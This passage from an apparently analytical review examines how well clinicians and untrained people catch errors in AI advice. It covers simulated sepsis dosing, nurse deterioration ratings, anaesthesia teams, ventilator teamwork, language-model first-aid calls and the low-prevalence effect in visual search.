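The fair figure to compare with the 92% is therefore between 36% and 65%. If a request for help counts as a success when the advice is unsafe, it should count as a drawback when the advice is safe, because a senior doctor has to leave another patient to respond.

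Doctors let 13 unsafe doses through, and in seven of those cases they had asked for help. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have refused the dose. That is plausible, but senior doctors in the same experiment also let some unsafe doses through. If the seniors called in stopped unsafe doses as often as those in the experiment did, roughly one of the seven doses would still have reached the patient.

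The requests are also weak evidence that the doctors had noticed anything wrong. Doctors wanted help with 40% of patients before they had seen any advice from the AI, so they would have asked for it in about five of the 13 cases anyway. Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. The published percentages imply that juniors let about seven unsafe doses through and wanted help with five of them, which is their usual rate. A junior who checks everything with a senior does protect her patients if a senior is free, but that protection comes from the hospital's hierarchy and would work just as well if she had no idea that the AI was wrong.

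Unsafe advice raised the share of doctors who wanted help from 40% to 57%. Most of the increase must have come from doctors who would have stopped the AI anyway, since they made about 36 of the 43 requests.

Junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe doses and senior doctors stopped 83%. When requests for help are included, the figures are 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Neither difference was statistically significant. The main results were no different for the roughly one-fifth of doctors who had previously been involved in AI research.

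### How the advice moved doses, and what the nurse added

A doctor can reject the AI's recommended dose and still be influenced by it. After safe advice, doctors changed their fluid rate by an average of 80 ml an hour and their noradrenaline dose by 0.01 micrograms. After unsafe advice, the average changes were 40 ml an hour and 0.08 micrograms. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors' first noradrenaline doses differed from the group's average for the same patient by about 0.04 micrograms. Unsafe advice therefore changed noradrenaline doses by about twice the ordinary difference between a doctor and her colleagues.

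Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from usual practice. This fits the fluid figures but not the noradrenaline ones. The weight of advice, which is the share of the way doctors moved towards a recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. If doctors move a similar share of the way towards any advice, they will change their doses most when the advice is furthest from their original dose.

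One patient was an 84-year-old woman with a urinary infection. The safe dose of noradrenaline for her was 0.09 micrograms, and the unsafe dose was 0.75. The unsafe advice clearly changed what doctors prescribed for her, but not among those who had declined a second opinion. The doctors whom the AI swayed most also seem to have been unsure of themselves, which is reassuring where help is available.

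After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse challenged the doctor's decision up to three times. If the doctor decided to stop the AI, the nurse said that it had learned from far more patients than they had seen, and asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it and how well protected they would be if the family found out they had gone against it. If the doctor decided to let the dose through, the nurse argued for stopping it.

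The doctor's decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose changed their minds and accepted it, which would lower the overall stop rate from 83% to 80%. The nurse's doubts did not lead any doctor to stop an unsafe dose they had already accepted, although probably only six or seven doctors had accepted one.

Festor and colleagues report that 95% of doctors did not give way, with a confidence interval from 87% to 103%. The upper end is impossible, and results from using the usual formula, which is unreliable near 100%. Two of the 38 doctors gave way, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 1% to 18% for the true share who would. If the true share were 18%, a persuasive colleague would be as big a danger as the doctor's own failure to notice the error. The researchers think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal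 position could have protected the two doctors, but they did not test one.

### Where the doctors looked

All the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the glasses produced usable data for only 19 of them. The reported percentages imply that these were 13 of the 17 junior doctors and only 6 of the 21 senior ones, so the gaze results are mostly about juniors. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, which suggests that the loss of data biased the sample, although Festor and colleagues found no evidence that it did.

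The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37%. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This increase of a quarter was not statistically significant, but *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* acknowledges that the sample was too small to detect a difference of this kind. The paper attributes the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. However, if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30%.

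Doctors also had little to gain from reading the explanations more closely. Each patient's four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, because varying them would have required more groups of doctors. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

Doctors looked at the chart, the monitor and the mannequin no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors showed no outward wish to "debug" the advice. The doctors may not have checked it, or they may have had no need to.

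The second reading fits the experiment better. The doctors had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had already settled on a dose, and the patient had not changed since. A doctor who has just prescribed 0.04 micrograms can see that 0.47 is wrong without the chart. The blink rates also support this reading, because people tend to blink less when they concentrate. Doctors blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient and the clinical data, and about 20 times a minute while looking at the AI's screen. They seem to have thought hard about the patient and then compared the AI's numbers with their own.

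This explanation does not account for the 13 unsafe doses that doctors accepted. Those doctors either missed the error or saw the dose and convinced themselves it was right, and a second look at the chart might have helped them. Comparing the gaze of doctors who caught an error with that of doctors who missed one would test this, but nineteen doctors with two unsafe recommendations each would provide only six or seven misses, which is too few.

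*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that researchers should ask whether people go back to the original evidence when an AI's output deserves scrutiny, as well as whether they accept the output. This makes most sense for chest X-rays, which the paper studies, because a doctor may have to search the image again to judge the AI's claim. In the sepsis experiment, the evidence was a handful of numbers that a doctor could remember without looking again.

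An AI's natural mistakes can be much harder to spot than these extreme doses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 57% of the consultations where it made a mistake. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, since the figure was 40% when doctors did not see the suggestion.

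### How certain the stop rates are

Each of the 38 doctors judged two unsafe recommendations and four safe ones. Festor and colleagues analysed the 76 unsafe trials as if each came from a different doctor.

The design effect from the previous section shows how much difference this makes, but we have to assume the correlation between one doctor's answers because the paper does not report it. Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 when they planned their experiment on similar decisions. The table applies 0.1 and 0.4 to the stop rates.

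| Correlation within a doctor | 95% interval, unsafe advice stopped | 95% interval, safe advice stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published, before rounding) | 74% to 91% | 22% to 36% |
| 0.1 | 74% to 92% | 21% to 37% |
| 0.4 | 73% to 93% | 18% to 40% |

The correction is small for unsafe advice because each doctor gave only two answers. It is larger for safe advice. If the correlation between a doctor's answers is 0.4, the 152 trials provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. The main finding holds even at that correlation, with doctors stopping unsafe advice at least 39 percentage points more often than safe advice.

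The small number of patients is a bigger weakness than the repeated answers. If the researchers spread the unsafe advice evenly, about 13 doctors saw each patient's unsafe dose, and some doses were probably easier to recognise as unsafe than others. A correlation of 0.1 between different doctors' answers about the same patient would widen the interval for unsafe advice to 70–95%. Even that interval is optimistic, because the formula works best with many patients and this study had six. Sivaraman and colleagues also used six cases, but their statistical model allowed for differences between cases as well as between doctors.

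The results by seniority contain an error. The paper gives stop rates of 79% for juniors, 83% for seniors and 83% overall, but with 17 juniors and 21 seniors, the first two rates give 62 stops out of 76, or 82%, one stop too few for the overall rate. A senior rate of 86% would match the overall rate, so the printed 83% may be a slip. The p-value is further off, since the paper reports 0.11 for the difference between juniors and seniors, but the test it describes gives about 0.66 for these rates. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the experiment found no clear difference by seniority, though there were too few misses to detect a moderate one.

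### What "unsafe" means when nobody knows the right dose

All of these rates depend on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but sepsis treatment has no agreed set of correct answers. The international guidelines of 2026 suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, but on low-certainty evidence, according to *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*. The guideline panel could recommend neither generous nor restricted fluids for patients who still need help after that. The review *Sepsis* reports that two large trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in deaths between restricting fluid and the comparison strategies. Some treatments lead to fewer deaths than others, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out that a doctor cannot necessarily know which ones at the time.

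Festor and colleagues based their idea of an unsafe dose on an earlier paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards and noted that experts had reached no consensus. One hazard was to give a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour. The 2022 study then looked for these hazards in an American intensive care database. When a patient's mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) was below 55, well under the usual target of about 65, the treating clinicians had done this in 53.7% of 29,089 data points.

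It is more likely that the rule is too crude than that intensive care doctors leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. The clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment when the patient had less organ failure and lower lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. They may have decided to tolerate a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well.

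The labels in the simulation are better supported, because the researchers chose each one for a particular patient and gave a clinical reason. They relied on the judgement of the team's doctors rather than applying the cut-offs mechanically. For instance, they labelled 40 ml of fluid an hour without noradrenaline as unsafe for a patient with very low blood pressure, even though 40 ml is above the 20 ml cut-off. The 93% agreement in the pilot is good evidence that the unsafe doses were bad, but much weaker evidence that each safe dose was the best available.

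#### Refusing a safe dose

That patient was a 50-year-old man with pneumonia. The safe recommendation for him was 900 ml of fluid an hour and no noradrenaline yet. The researchers accept in their notes that a doctor could reasonably start both treatments at once. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* supports them, finding that an early vasopressor is safe and reduces the amount of fluid patients receive, but does not improve survival when every patient gets it. A doctor who worried about the man's lungs could therefore give good care by refusing the 900 ml and starting noradrenaline. The researchers would count her refusal as stopping safe advice.

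Such disagreements are common. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that before the doctors saw any advice, their fluid rates differed from the group's average for the same patient by 217 ml an hour. Any single recommendation is therefore bound to look wrong to some of them. Doctors stopped 29% of the safe doses, and they would probably have replaced some of these with worse doses, some with equally good ones, and a few with better ones. Only replacing a good dose with a worse one is a failure of oversight. The experiment recorded what each doctor prescribed instead, but it can't separate the three cases because nobody had scored those alternatives.

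Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues had five specialists rate every possible treatment for each of six patients, from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. The ratings make it possible to judge both a doctor's decision to reject the AI's advice and the treatment she chose instead. They also show how much doctors can reasonably disagree. The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because its members' ratings were more than three points apart, and it rated up to four treatments as equally good for one patient. Doctors without AI chose a top-rated treatment only 47% of the time and, as a group, chose nearly eight different treatments per patient. The ratings are opinions, and Sivaraman and colleagues call them an imperfect stand-in for whether patients survive.

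*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a way to test AI advice when the correct treatment isn't known. In this "Clinician Turing Test", 350 clinicians try to tell an AI's recommendations from the treatments that real clinicians gave. If they can't, the researchers would take this as a strong early sign that the advice is safe. But the test measures how closely the advice resembles current practice, so an AI that copied doctors' bad habits could pass, and one that found a better treatment for sepsis might fail.

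The simulation has a similar limitation. Its unsafe doses were ones that most intensive care doctors would find inappropriate, so the 83% measures how often a doctor rejects what her colleagues would also reject. If the whole profession wrongly believed a dose was safe, the researchers would have labelled it safe, and a doctor who accepted it would have counted as correct. Developers also hope that AI will eventually recommend unusual doses that are better than the usual ones. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma", because the doctor is given nothing to help her tell good unusual advice from bad. A doctor who rejected every unusual dose would do very well in this experiment, but she would also reject an unusual dose that a real patient needed.

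## Simulated deterioration, anaesthesia and emergency calls

The doctors in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses. In a larger American experiment, people judging which patients were heading for an emergency coped far worse with a misleading AI. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University who study how people work with complex machines, published the experiment in June 2025.

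The three researchers tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, 462 participants in all. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, the researchers write in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The scale ran from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were having an emergency and low concern for the rest.

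Participants could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For some cases they had only this information, and for others the AI added a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting the relevant data, or both.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with no AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The researchers measured each change relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, not as a percentage of correct answers, so a decline can exceed 100%.

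Suppose unaided participants give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. On the most natural reading of the figures, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close the gap, so the ratings would no longer help decide which patient to see first. A 120% loss would reverse it to −0.6, meaning participants would be slightly more worried about the patients in less danger.

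The percentages describe the AI's best and worst predictions, so the effect in a hospital would depend on how often each occurred. If the AI made its best predictions for 95% of patients and its worst for 5%, the average improvement would still be about 52%, using the middle of each range. That average would look like a great success to the hospital, although for one patient in 20 its nurses would do worse than if they had guessed. Morey and colleagues object to average scores for this reason.

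The ratings cannot be converted into stop rates, because participants did not have to accept or refuse anything, and a nurse whose concern falls from 8 to 6 may still call the rapid response team.

#### The red bar and the highlighted data

Adding the annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had the same helpful and harmful effects as the prediction, but weaker. Participants followed a wrong prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told the university that whatever effect the annotations had was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator".

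The percentage bar may have influenced participants more than the explanation because it was closer to the rating they had to give. Someone rating concern from 0 to 10 can convert a percentage almost directly into a score, but has to work out what a highlighted heart rate means. If that is the reason, a hospital can't rely on an explanation to protect nurses from a wrong prediction on the same screen.

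Morey and colleagues also report that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. They believe the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. They give no figures for this belief in AI Frontiers, and it would be hard to establish from ratings of concern alone.

#### What students can show

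The twelve licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the participants. Each rated ten patients, giving 120 ratings, or about 30 for each version of the tool if the researchers spread them evenly. That is too few to show how qualified nurses respond to the worst predictions. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but most of those differences were between students at different points in their training, so it can't show the effect of 15 years on a ward.

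Experienced nurses would probably resist better, as experienced radiologists did in the mammogram study. But Rayo considers students a target population for these tools, and many of them will soon work night shifts on ordinary wards. The results are a reason for concern about new nurses, though they are weak evidence about how senior nurses would perform.

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because participants had the skill to judge some cases on which the AI performed poorly. They found these cases easy without the AI, but when they were shown misleading predictions for them, they stopped using that skill and mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

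Once participants could see the AI's predictions, they began to make its mistakes as well as their own. This also undermines the simplest argument for a second check, that each will catch the other's errors. A hospital might have expected that from testing them separately, because people and the AI tended to fail on different patients and their errors looked close to independent.

### Joint Activity Testing

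Morey and Rayo's laboratory developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to find problems of this kind before a hospital installs a system. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the method as measuring how well people and machine perform together as the challenge to them increases. Testers choose cases ranging from easy to hard, with AI advice ranging from good to bad, and people work through them with and without the AI.

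The testers plot performance against case difficulty on a joint performance graph and look for brittleness, a point at which performance collapses. Two early-warning tools could have the same average score even if one becomes gradually less helpful as cases get harder and the other works well until it fails completely. A nurse has a better chance of coping with the first, because its decline gives her some warning.

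The researchers want developers to be required to test people and AI together, across both strong and weak AI performance, before anyone uses AI in safety-critical work, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Both requirements follow from the nursing results, because testing the AI's accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage, nor would testing people and AI together only on cases the AI got right.

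Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, lists the graphs' ability to help predict what will happen in untested situations among the method's advantages. This is the hardest claim to believe, because if performance can collapse suddenly, a line drawn through ten cases gives little idea of where it will do so. The review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive", and until the nursing study most of the laboratory's projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

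Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, expensive and requires expertise, and they are writing software and a simplified guide to make it easier. They also warn developers against fixing each failure a test finds and then declaring the system safe, because every test misses some failures and a fix can cause new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. The group's design advice, developed further in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), starts from the same concern. The first item in an early version was that a machine should show people where its model of the world is wrong, even if it cannot detect the error itself.

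### Why the doctors resisted and the students did not

The two experiments differ in at least four ways, and any of them could explain the gap.

Expertise is the obvious possible explanation for the difference, since the Imperial participants were intensive care doctors and most of those at Ohio State were undergraduates. But junior doctors at Imperial stopped nearly as many unsafe doses as senior ones, and the students could judge many of the patients correctly on their own. Expertise may have helped more by giving doctors the confidence to keep the right answer than by supplying it.

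The errors at Imperial were also far easier to see, because the researchers had planted extreme doses. A wrong probability is rarely that obvious. If the AI gives a patient a 10% risk and she collapses an hour later, the prediction may have been wrong or she may have been the one in ten. A nurse can only recognise the error by comparing the number with her own assessment of the patient, which she may not have made yet.

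Doctors at Imperial had to prescribe a dose before they saw the AI's. The descriptions of the nursing experiment in AI Frontiers and by Ohio State University don't mention participants first rating the same patient without the AI. Answering first gives a person something to compare with the AI's answer, which should help most when the AI's error is large. But physicians in the heart-sound trial did no better with a failing AI when they judged first, so judging first can't be a dependable safeguard.

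The researchers also asked the two groups different questions. Doctors said whether they would stop the AI, which captures only outright refusal, while students gave a rating from 0 to 10, which also captures small shifts. The groups might have looked more alike if the students had been asked whether they would let the AI cancel a call to the rapid response team, or if the doctors had been judged only by how far their doses moved.

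Of these, the size of the error seems the most likely main cause, because the Imperial team chose doses that nearly all their colleagues would reject. To test this, researchers would have to show the same clinicians both subtle and extreme errors, and ask only half of them for a judgement first. Until they do, a hospital should not apply the doctors' 83% to software that predicts deterioration.

### An operating theatre crisis

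In both experiments one person judged one patient, but an anaesthetist in a crisis works with a nurse and can ring a senior colleague. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) studied how decision support affects such a team. They simulated an appendix operation at a German teaching hospital, with two actors as surgeons and a mannequin as the anaesthetised patient. Fourteen teams, each with one anaesthetist and one anaesthetic nurse, took over the patient's care. Two minutes later, the patient's heart rate began to rise and his oxygen level began to fall.

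He had malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to certain anaesthetic gases in people with a particular genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, and its early signs fit many other conditions. The team has to stop the gas, switch to another anaesthetic and give the drug dantrolene.

Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned seven of the teams to use a touchscreen system called Cassandra. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed it alongside the six most likely alternatives, each with a row of boxes for its symptoms. A box turned green if the patient had the symptom, and the team could confirm or change the marking. In this prototype, a researcher in the control room updated the symptoms by hand to imitate automatic detection. Wolf and colleagues do not report deliberately introducing any errors.

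#### How the talk changed

Some teams without Cassandra talked constantly and others hardly at all. The anaesthetist often rang a senior physician and listed the evidence for a diagnosis, while the nurse heard only one side of the conversation. Wolf and colleagues judged that the call did not influence the decision in five of six teams, because the anaesthetist had already made it.

With Cassandra, the anaesthetist and nurse mostly worked through the symptoms together, reading them aloud and pointing at the boxes. Nurses gave their opinions more often. In one team, the nurse persuaded a hesitant anaesthetist to settle on malignant hyperthermia by counting its green boxes and comparing them with those of the other diagnoses. All seven teams with Cassandra ordered an arterial blood gas test, which can confirm several of the signs, but some of the other teams never did. Nurses with Cassandra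 rated their workload about 28% lower, while the anaesthetists' ratings did not differ significantly.

This is better teamwork by the usual standards of anaesthesia, but the experiment can't show whether it made diagnoses more accurate. All 14 teams reached the right diagnosis because the scenario ended only when they ordered dantrolene. Wolf and colleagues call the diagnoses with Cassandra "more reliable and sound" because those teams were more thorough, checking more symptoms and alternatives.

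Teams with Cassandra took 545 seconds on average to order the drug, compared with 519 for the others. With only seven teams in each group, the published figures are compatible with Cassandra making teams anything from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

Teams with Cassandra concentrated on getting the diagnosis right, which delayed precautions such as turning off the gas. Teams without it tended to suspect the gas early and turn it off before they were sure, which was what the patient needed. Switching to another anaesthetic would have done no harm even if they had been wrong. Confirming a diagnosis first is worthwhile before an irreversible treatment, but it can be a mistake when the treatment is harmless. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the screen should show harmless precautions next to the symptoms.

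Cassandra also partly replaced the senior physician. Teams that had it usually called the physician later, to report the diagnosis and ask for more staff. The delay mattered little here, because the earlier calls had changed almost nothing. But if the screen had been wrong, fewer people outside the team could have pointed out the error, and the nurse's count of green boxes would have supported the wrong treatment.

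### Speaking up with a ventilator

In the earlier *Human-AI teaming* (2023), Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues observed larger teams with a machine that actually acted by itself. They divided 180 intensive care doctors and nurses from a Swiss hospital into 45 teams of four. Each team treated a mannequin simulating a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusted its own settings to the patient's readings, so the staff were on the loop. The staff had worked with it for nearly three years on average.

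The researchers studied transactive memory, which is a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. For example, a nurse may know that the patient is allergic to a drug, and the ventilator may have recorded a trend in his breathing that nobody has noticed. The researchers also studied speaking up, which they defined as offering information that contradicts what others are saying or doing.

A trained observer classified 9,850 events in the videos, and the researchers then looked for pairs of events that occurred in sequence more often than expected by chance. The results are z-values, and those above 1.96 count as statistically significant.

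| What followed a look at the ventilator's information | Better-performing teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody proposed a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Somebody spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |

After someone got information from a colleague rather than from the AI, new hypotheses were less common than expected by chance in all the teams, and speaking up was generally less common too. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt they can attribute to a machine, because they risk less embarrassment if the doubt is wrong.

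They conclude that only the better teams benefited, but a result that is significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. Comparing the groups directly gives a z of about 1.0 for hypotheses, well within the range of chance, and about 3.0 for speaking up. The second figure is probably too high, because it was calculated as if thousands of events from 45 teams were independent. The study was also observational, so skilled teams may simply have made better use of the ventilator.

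These findings do not measure oversight of the AI, because the researchers planted no fault in the ventilator and the members who spoke up were contradicting what the team was saying or doing. Still, they fit what happened with Cassandra, where nurses argued more readily when they could point to a screen. At Imperial, the experimenter playing the nurse had no such support and never persuaded a doctor to stop an unsafe dose. If the machine is right, one that supports a nurse's doubts could therefore help a team catch its own mistakes.

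### Bystanders who could not judge the advice

People who call an ambulance usually know much less about medicine than nurses do. For *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 students and staff at an American university who had no first-aid training. Each entered a cubicle where a mannequin lay face down, with fake blood pumping from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and a language model, which the researchers call ChatGPT-3, answered as the emergency call-taker. They had told it to keep every reply under 30 words and ask one question at a time.

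Only five participants controlled the bleeding. The other 20 failed to use padding, press firmly on the wound or keep pressing.

The AI's instructions varied from caller to caller. It told 96% of them to apply pressure but only 72% to maintain it. It told about half to reposition the victim and a fifth to use a tourniquet or look for materials to make one. These steps can cause harm in the wrong situation. When the AI asked one caller whether the victim was conscious and breathing, she answered no. It did not ask which of the two she meant or mention chest compressions. It later told her to keep monitoring his breathing, then thanked her and said goodbye.

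Participants generally found the instructions accurate and easy to follow. Trust in the AI, scored from 5 to 25, averaged 18.0 among those who controlled the bleeding and 18.6 among those who did not. The only participant to earn full marks for first aid gave the AI 14, one of the lowest trust scores, while the only one to give it 25 had the lowest possible mark for first aid.

The results do not establish that bad advice caused the failures. Successful and unsuccessful callers heard mostly the same instructions, and no group worked alone or with a human call-taker. Some of the 20 might have done even worse without help. The scores show that a caller's trust is not a useful sign of whether the first aid is working.

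The callers were in the loop in the basic sense that only they could act on the victim. They had the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but they lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad instruction. They also seldom tried to find out more, asking a question in only 11% of their turns.

*Clinician-AI Collaboration for Decision Support in Telemedicine* (Harari, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) reports a small randomised trial of adding a clinician to AI support. Twenty untrained students faced a simulated cardiac arrest in an augmented-reality headset. All could consult ChatGPT, and half also had a one-minute call with a clinician who could read their ChatGPT conversation. Students trusted the support more when a clinician was involved, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.8. The researchers did not measure whether the students' resuscitation improved, so it is unclear whether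 the extra trust was justified.

### What the studies measured, and what came after

| Study | Participants | Task | Source of AI errors | Main outcome | Was oversight measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors | Prescribe for sepsis | Planted, extreme doses | 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe doses stopped | Yes, through a hypothetical question |
| Morey and colleagues | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Rate concern for ten patients | The algorithm's predictions for past cases | Up to 67% better or 120% worse | Partly: effects of right and wrong predictions, but no refusals |
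| Wolf and colleagues | 14 anaesthetic teams | Diagnose a crisis during surgery | None reported | More shared checking, no clear change in speed | No |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | 45 intensive care teams | Diagnose and treat a mannequin | None planted | More speaking up after ventilator information in better teams | No |
| Grace and colleagues | 25 untrained adults | Control bleeding | The language model's own mistakes | Five succeeded, trust similar either way | No |
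| Harari and colleagues | 20 untrained students | Manage a cardiac arrest | Any made by the language model, not counted | More trust with a clinician involved | No |

The ventilator and bleeding studies are early work on systems that are now old. Bienefeld and colleagues published the year language models were first reaching hospitals, and expected them to offer teams much more than a ventilator could. Grace and colleagues ran their sessions between February and April 2024. A current model would very likely give steadier instructions, so the failure of 20 of the 25 callers is a poor estimate of how callers would do today. Their ignorance of first aid would remain a problem with any model.

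In later research, Wolf and colleagues included the comparison group that the ventilator study lacked, and Morey and colleagues separated the effects of good and bad predictions. Research on AI that acts more independently is at an earlier stage. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on such systems, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. It found no studies of who is accountable for AI-related errors or how patients obtain redress.

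## What the simulations leave unmeasured

To protect a patient from a bad AI recommendation, a doctor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a better option and act in time. She also has to keep doing this for months. The 83% stop rate from the Imperial College simulation mainly measures whether doctors notice that something is wrong.

A study needs to record both whether a doctor says she would stop the AI and what she prescribes herself, because the first doesn't show whether the AI influenced her. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. But they changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, so many of the experts who let an error pass were not misled by it.

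The Imperial doctors did not have to say what was wrong with a dose. A doctor who refuses a dose because it looks too high, without tracing the problem to the pressure sensor on its pole, will get another bad recommendation an hour later. The simulation also had no scores for the doses doctors chose instead, unlike the on-screen cases of Sivaraman and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues timed their anaesthetic teams but reported no planted errors, so nobody knows how quickly those teams would have recovered from bad advice.

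None of the simulations followed the same people for months. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that track clinicians from simulation into practice. They also point out that simulation centres score teamwork with tools designed for teams of people, and that these tools do not measure how good a decision to override an AI was.

### When errors are rare

One in three recommendations in the Imperial simulation was unsafe. No hospital would knowingly use software that erred so often, so doctors in practice would be looking for much rarer errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with pictures that resembled airport baggage scans.

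In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half could press a key to take back their previous answer. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) gave a similar task to 100 students.

| Share of targets missed | Target in 50% of pictures | In 10% | In 1% or 2% |
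|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Miyazaki, not filmed | 6% | 19% | 33% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many searchers had seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit. A doctor who has tapped "accept" fifty times might also respond too quickly. However, Miyazaki notes that letting searchers correct their answers helped only marginally in later experiments with harder searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

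Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed roughly the same. The threshold shift was not significantly smaller in professional searchers than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker than the pooled estimate.

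An AI that is wrong once in 100 recommendations may make any particular kind of mistake only once in several thousand. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

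#### Radiologists at work and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the most realistic medical test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising an added mammogram. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

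The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

Besides facing a different prevalence, the clinic readers had a normal day's work to get through. False positives were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the clinic readers had differed only in using a higher threshold, that drop would correspond to missing about 17% of cancers, well below the 30% they missed. Something else about the clinic may have made the cancers harder to spot, but chance could also explain the gap, because both clinic figures rest on only 50 cases.

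Other results point the other way. Nine radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) read the same mammograms significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. In *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab based diagnostic imaging studies*, the share of cancers in the test set made little difference to AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. But AUC can stay the same when radiologists raise their threshold and miss more cancers, so this result contradicts Evans and colleagues less than it seems.

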